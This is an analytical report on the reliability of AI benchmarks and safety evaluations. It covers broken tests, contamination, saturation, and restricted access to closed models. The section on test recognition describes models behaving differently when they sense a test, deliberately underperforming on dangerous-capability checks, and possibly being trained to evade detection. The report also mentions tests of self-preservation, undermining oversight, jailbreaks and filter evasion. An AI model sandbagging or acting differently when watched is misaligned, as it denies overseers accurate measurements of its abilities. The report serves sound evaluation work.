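OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. If no model could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on the full test would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that,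 so their slow progress was a poor measure of their programming ability.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that test suite also. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the advice. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. Some tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

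FrontierMath contains hundreds of original maths problems, many of which would take a researcher hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After the full review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these were 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, says that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. One would expect this from wrong answer keys, because they penalise every model that gets the right answer.

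Faults like these are more serious when a decision depends on a fixed score. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right on a chemistry test, but the answer key has 25 errors. Even a model that knew all the chemistry would score only 75, so the safeguards would never come into force. A ranking of several companies' models on the same test might still look sensible and not reveal the problem.

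The remedy is to audit the questions, number each corrected version of the test and rerun older models on it. OpenAI notes that AI models now make faults much easier to find. Auditors should also check questions that models pass. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss faults that raised scores.

### Contamination

A model can also get a question right because the answer was in its training data. The SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, which many developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could recall the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

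GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered a later version of the software, including a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not mention. Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Memory may not explain all of them, but contamination can raise scores by as much as the progress people are trying to measure.

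The ranking of developers' models might still be roughly right if they had all seen the same answers, but developers use different data, filter it differently, and have unequal access to tests. For example, OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Such access can make a comparison harder to trust even if nobody misuses it.

Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, since it may fail on new problems. On a test of refusals, they make it look safer than it is. A developer that trains its model to refuse a published list of harmful requests will get an excellent score, even if the model answers the same requests when they are reworded.

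Test designers can write new questions, keep questions off the public web, or mark them with a distinctive string of text, called a canary, so that developers can filter them out of training data. SWE-bench Pro was less affected by leaks than the older test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory, but it had other problems.

### Saturation

ExploitBench measures how well models build attacks on software flaws, so it is closer to a real danger than the mathematics and puzzle tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's next model also scores 100%, this test can't show whether it is better at hacking than Astra. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so later models can still score much higher.

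A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test requires, but it cannot show that the model falls short of a higher threshold. If models from two leading developers both get perfect scores, the results are little help in judging which is more dangerous.

A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* (2026) points out in its study of the safety benchmark HarmBench. A regulator that wants to know whether small open-weight models are catching up could keep running ExploitBench for years after the largest models have saturated it.

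Whether a test counts as saturated can depend on the harness. OpenAI claimed at Astra's launch that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, but on the standard harness it scored 37 points below that ceiling. Faulty questions can also put the ceiling below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, 84% may have been close to the highest score a model could achieve honestly.

### Models that recognise a test

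A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, or do badly on purpose when a task looks like a check for dangerous skills.

Suppose two models would each misuse a password they came across in 10% of cases, but never when they recognise a test. The first model recognises 80% of tests and the second only 20%. Evaluators would see misuse in 2% of cases from the first model and 8% from the second. The first would look four times safer, although both are equally dangerous in ordinary use.

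METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, but if later models seem much better behaved, METR might worry more, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. But METR says ruling out evasion would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release evaluation does not provide.

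### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a score free of all these problems would measure harm only indirectly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls many safety scores a proxy of a proxy, because designers turn a broad idea into a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. Of the benchmarks it reviewed, 68% used only single exchanges with a model, whereas someone trying to make a virus would probably need help for weeks.

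*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives that kind of help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each over eight weeks. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

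Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

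The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

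When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, this estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

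### What the trial can show

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it cannot rule out a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but with rates of around 6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main outcome.

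The results should also make us cautious about benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3, one of the available models, had scored twice as high as the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions include the details an expert would notice, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences in the cloning task. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

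The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into one project. But a determined attacker might have had more practice with AI than the four hours of training participants received, or better software around the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also not direct evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2 is more recent, but it was graded on written reports, not laboratory work.

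The trial cannot rank developers, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models. A trial that could rank them would have to be very large. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, or 1.42 times as many successes, would take about 1,500 people per group. The difference between two leading companies' models is probably smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, so a trial comparing those models would need even more people.

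Trials that measure how much practical help a model gives people could make benchmark scores easier to interpret. If researchers ran one with an open-weight reference model, later testers could run the same model on any new biology benchmark and see which score corresponds to the help measured in the trial. The closed models of 2025 are less suitable because their developers can withdraw them.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

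Tests of honesty, ethics or resistance to misuse can mislead in another way, because they may partly measure a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each model. They then measured how closely the ranking of chat models by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On each safety benchmark, a higher score is supposed to be better.

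| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks weapons-related knowledge | −88% |

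Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more closely with general capability than many capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

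A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more may mislead its users less often, which is a benefit. But the developer would have got most of that benefit anyway by making the model more capable, and the same model may be more useful to a criminal. If developer A beats developer B on TruthfulQA, the reason may simply be that A's model is larger.

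The WMDP result has the opposite sign because Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe. A developer therefore can't make its WMDP score look safer by using a bigger model. But the correlation is so strong that, for comparing companies, the test mostly repeats what a general capability index already shows. The test is more informative about exceptions, such as a capable model whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data.

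*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) later supported the concern, including the finding in a wider review of benchmarks that do not measure what they claim to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) raised a different concern in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. Two developers could therefore each choose a different reputable test of bias, and each could outscore the other on the test it chose.

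Results on BBQ, a popular test of bias, depend heavily on which score is used. Some of its questions give enough information for a correct answer, while others do not, and on those a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Ren and colleagues found that results on the first kind correlated with capability at 77%, and results on the second kind at −37%. Desai and colleagues likewise found that BBQ accuracy resembled tests of reasoning more than other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report for new models.

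The same difficulty affects AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks which were unsafe. Its main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall that the institutes used for reading comprehension. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

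F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*).

In R-Judge, *π* is 52.7%, so this useless strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. It would score 0.5, no better than guessing, on a measure that weighted safe and unsafe records equally.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, calling 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm gives a model the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it, so some of the small model's apparent safety may be incompetence. Incompetence would still offer protection for now, but that protection would disappear as the model improved.

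Wang and colleagues also found that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A comparison of the leading developers' newest models would also include only about seven.

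## How secrecy and unreleased models limit comparison

OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and the tests that check the answers are public. Outsiders cannot audit a company's private test of weapons-related skills, and they often cannot test the strongest version of its model. Companies have good reasons for much of this secrecy, but it makes their results harder to check and compare.

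### Four things a company can keep secret

If a company keeps its model's parameters secret, it decides who can test the model, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. Outsiders can send questions to the company's service, but they cannot keep a copy of the model to retest next year. They also cannot train the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to see what an attacker might get from it. These limits mainly weaken the premise that elicitation was equally good for both models. They also make it hard for a company to use a rival's closed model as its safe reference under the EU's Code of Practice.

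A company may use a stronger version of its public model internally, or sell one to selected customers. Testing the public model then gives outsiders an accurate result for that model, but doesn't measure the risks of the stronger version. Someone could steal that version, a customer could misuse it, or it could cause damage on the company's own computers.

When safeguards are secret, it is hard to tell why a product refused a request. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An attacker who gets past a filter can get whatever the model behind it will produce, so two products that refuse equally often may pose very different risks. But companies can't reveal everything about their filters, because a full description of what a filter looks for would help people evade it.

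When the test questions are secret, readers get a score but cannot run the test on another model or check the answer key. This can happen even with an open-weight model. Anyone can download gpt-oss, but only OpenAI and its partners can repeat the private tests OpenAI ran on it. Publishing the questions would not help much if the company never released the model it tested.

### Versions the public cannot test

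Anthropic stressed the hacking risk of Claude Mythos Preview and at first gave the model only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. So most researchers had to rely on results from Anthropic and the few organisations with access.

The UK's AISI was one of them, and it tested two checkpoints with the same name. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one in 6 of 10. Chance could explain that difference, but the later checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic's partners received the later checkpoint, so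 a reader who had seen only the earlier results would have underestimated the model in use.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at finding software flaws and at building attacks that exploit them. The public evidence is stronger for the claim about building attacks, because the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI combined mostly measure that skill. For finding flaws, the Decoder article cites XBOW, a security firm with access to the model. XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Researchers without access cannot check these figures.

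Outside access can also show that a restricted model is less exceptional than it seems. AISI found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, completed The Last Ones as often as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. Only a body that could test both models could have made this comparison. Developments Today concluded that similar abilities might already be emerging in several leading models.

OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra differently. The public can use the model, but its standard safeguards block nearly all the exploit-building requests that it completes for vetted defenders under Daybreak Blue. An outsider testing it with an ordinary account would therefore mostly measure the safeguards. That is the right measurement for estimating what a casual criminal could get from Astra today, but a poor guide to what a criminal could do after taking over a defender's account or finding a reliable way around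 the filters.

Outsiders know least about unreleased models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover such models because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. Companies can also differ in when outside testing ends. In a 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely. xAI said that its outside tests of Grok 4 ended before broad internal use began. A reader comparing the two companies' published results would not see this difference.

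### How far open-weight models lag

If outsiders can't test the strongest closed models, they could test the best open-weight model instead and assume the closed ones are similar. Whether this works depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and used a lenient standard, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight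 model to have the higher score in its main estimate.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, shows why the standard matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150), released eight months earlier, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Its uncertainty range was 148.4 to 159.3, so under the lenient standard it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a newer model.

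On an average day, the best model scored 8 points higher than the best open-weight one, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

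*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking alone, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

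AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model gets stuck, the range also doesn't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

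AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. A company could train its model heavily on programming, which would help with hacking, but remove virology papers from the training data. Its model might then be four months behind in hacking and two years behind in biology. Another company might do the reverse. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

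Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag in hacking at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months on its hacking index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The agreement is reassuring about hacking, but biology seems to have no comparable estimate.

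### Why a lag does not bound the frontier

A four-month lag means that the best open-weight model matches a closed model from four months ago, but it doesn't measure how much stronger the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index.

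The difference was especially large in hacking because of a jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with Mythos Preview until one does.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to release the model's parameters. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had first completed the range in April, so by this measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. But the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 had not caught up in reliability.

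Results on ExploitBench were further apart. Its 41 tasks involve flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. If Kimi K3 had the same chance of success on every task, a score of 0 out of 41 would show with 95% confidence that this chance was below

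1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%.

That is a useful limit on Kimi K3, but a tester with access only to this open-weight model could not have guessed that the leading closed models succeeded 49% of the time.

One might try to correct for the lag by assuming steady progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability, measured by how long a task models could complete, was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, the best closed model should manage tasks that are

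2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

times as long. If the open-weight model can do two-hour tasks, for example, the closed one should manage tasks of roughly four to six hours. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, so this correction would have been too small just when it mattered most.

An older open-weight model can still be a good reference for calibrating tests, because laboratories can use it to find differences between their methods even if the newest closed models are much better. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it. A tester can therefore run the same model again in two years to check whether a revised test has become easier.

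The reference also shows the minimum capability already available to attackers. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models, yet Epoch AI's page reports that it turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. So a closed model that is no better than the best open-weight one may still be dangerous.

A low price can make an open-weight model more useful to an attacker than its scores alone would indicate. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. In AISI's tests, both models also solved several short tasks every time, at $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

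### Secret and public tests

Secret questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's partly unpublished suite than on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. SecureBio restricts access to its virology test because a detailed question about why an attempt to grow a virus failed could help someone with the same problem.

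But errors in hidden questions can go unnoticed for a long time. Outside mathematicians, for example, could hardly have found the errors in FrontierMath's private problems. With a public test, a sceptic can read the questions, rerun the model and publish a correction. Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to choose the tests on which its model looks safest, since readers cannot see what else it could have asked.

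The case for secrecy is usually stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company cannot take back a question about making a pathogen once it is published. But companies could publish much more than they do, including the example question and grading details that the STREAM checklist calls for. They could also release old questions once these no longer pose a risk. Before testing, a company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions, but an auditor who sees them later can use it to confirm that the company did not replace any after seeing the results.

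### Letting a trusted body run the tests

Another solution is for a trusted body to keep the questions secret and run them on every company's models. AISI and CAISI did this when they compared Kimi K3 with American models on a mix of public and private benchmarks. The American models were tested without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Readers therefore got a comparison of ability without seeing the private questions, and no company had to release a model without safeguards to the public.

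A shared test with secret questions only works if the questions stay secret from the developers too. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could read each question as it arrives. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai did not store the questions or answers from outside tests. Anthropic uses a setting that stores no content, and OpenAI offered one on request where technically feasible. The EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories from undermining an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its questions and answers without permission.

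Even with good access, a trusted body may be able to run only some of its tests. AISI and CAISI ran a limited set on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. CAISI's estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Governments may also choose to review only some models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models for cyber risk, which reportedly covered certain closed models but no open-weight ones.

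Readers still have to trust the body's methods, since no one else can run its secret tests. But if AISI and another institute each ran their own secret tests on the same dozen open-weight models and published the scores, readers could see whether the two sets of tests ranked the models in the same order. Matching rankings would make a result for a closed model that only one institute could test more convincing.

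The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessments: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. Outsiders can do all three for one company without making its results comparable with other companies' results. The same outsiders need to test several companies' models with similar access to make the results comparable.

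In 2025, the companies gave quite different access. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found, mostly from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer | Access for outside testers | Longest test period before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early versions, through its programming interface | Not given | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |
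| OpenAI | Up to a version without trained refusals or filters | Two to three weeks | By testers, after company review for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | Filters off, no access to internals | Three to five weeks | The company wrote the internal reports and did not name the testers |
| xAI | Up to a version without trained refusals or filters | More than five weeks | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |
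| Z.ai | Up to a version without trained refusals or filters | Not given | By testers, without approval once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of such testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

These differences could easily affect a comparison. With its filters off, Gemini 2.5 Pro could still refuse a question because of its training, while the least restricted version of GPT-5 had no such training. If both scored 40% on a set of dangerous questions, Gemini might be the more capable model, because refusals could have lowered its score. Also, if one company's testers need approval to publish and another's do not, unfavorable findings about the first company are less likely to become public.

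### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Anthropic Safety Evaluation Results* (2025), OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these models were already publicly available. Each company ran its own internal tests on the other's models, and both relaxed some safeguards outside the models.

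Most of the tests measured propensities. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. They also tested the models' ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming, and whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them.

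Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially in helping with misuse. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

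Anthropic had an interest in finding that its own models were safer, so its praise for o3 is more convincing than it would have been from OpenAI. The agreement about GPT-4.1 is also good evidence, since it came from two sets of tests and OpenAI was criticising its own model.

An exchange like this can help separate a real difference between models from a home advantage. A developer's model may do well on the developer's own tests because its staff have spent months fixing the problems those tests reveal. Suppose developer A's model is truly better than developer B's by *d* points, and each model gains *h* points on its own developer's tests. A's lead is then *d* + *h* on A's tests and *d* − *h* on B's. If A leads by 10 points on its own tests and trails by 6 on B's, then *d* is 2 (the average of 10 and −6) and *h* is 8 (half the difference between them). A's model is slightly better, but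 8 points of its 10-point lead on its own tests come from home advantage.

The calculation works only if both companies test the same kind of behaviour on similar scales, and if each company's tests favour its own models to a similar degree. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests overlapped only in part. For example, one company tested for flattery and the other for hallucination. Outsiders also could not rerun the companies' internal tests, and the exercise did not compare the models' ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

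The results also dated quickly. By the time the companies published them, both had newer flagship models: Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5 was substantially better on flattery and hallucination, but that was its own assessment. The companies do not seem to have published a second exchange by early December 2026. A repeat with unreleased models would be more useful, though each company would have to show a rival its most valuable product.

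### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Brundage and colleagues want companies to be examined by independent auditors with access to confidential information, rather than by rivals. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and focus on a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

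Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when these no longer hold. For example, audit findings about the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint might have lapsed when Anthropic gave its partners the later one.

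The levels would let an outsider compare the quality of two audits, but not tell which company's model is more dangerous. A thorough AAL-2 audit might find serious problems at one company while a lighter AAL-1 audit of a safer company found none. Two audits at the same level might also use different tests. As of early December 2026, no leading developer seems to have published an audit described as meeting AAL-2.

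A 2025 standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and would ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present their findings.

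Some 2025 arrangements would probably have had trouble meeting the last condition. OpenAI, for instance, had the final say over what its system card included from outside testers' reports. Limited testing time is another problem. SecureBio had less time with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report than the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations.

If two evaluations met AEF-1, a reader would have less reason to worry that one team had been rushed or censored. The teams could still have used different tests, so their scores would not be directly comparable. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who already have enough access for someone to assess their work, so it does not help those whom companies turn away. The researchers used AEF-1's conditions in their study of twelve African evaluation projects. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing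 power and models never achieved more than partial independence.

### Embedded evaluators and the European Commission

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see models before release and learn which version staff were using, so they could help with secrecy about unreleased models, where outside tests are weakest.

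Outsiders could then compare the two companies' strongest internal models, which nobody can do now, if the same team worked at both companies, ran the same tests and could publish the results. If each company instead chose its own evaluators and approved their reports, the result would be two more accounts that are hard to compare. Neither company seems to have published findings from embedded evaluators by early December.

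All these arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation, but the European Commission can act without it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the information a company has provided is not enough to check compliance, or to investigate serious risks at EU level, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

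In principle, the European Commission could run one secret test on several companies' models, with the same settings and with filters off. But the EU AI Act does not require the Commission to publish the scores, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets. Its powers concern models on the EU market, so they probably do not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission does not seem to have published an evaluation of any model under Article 92.
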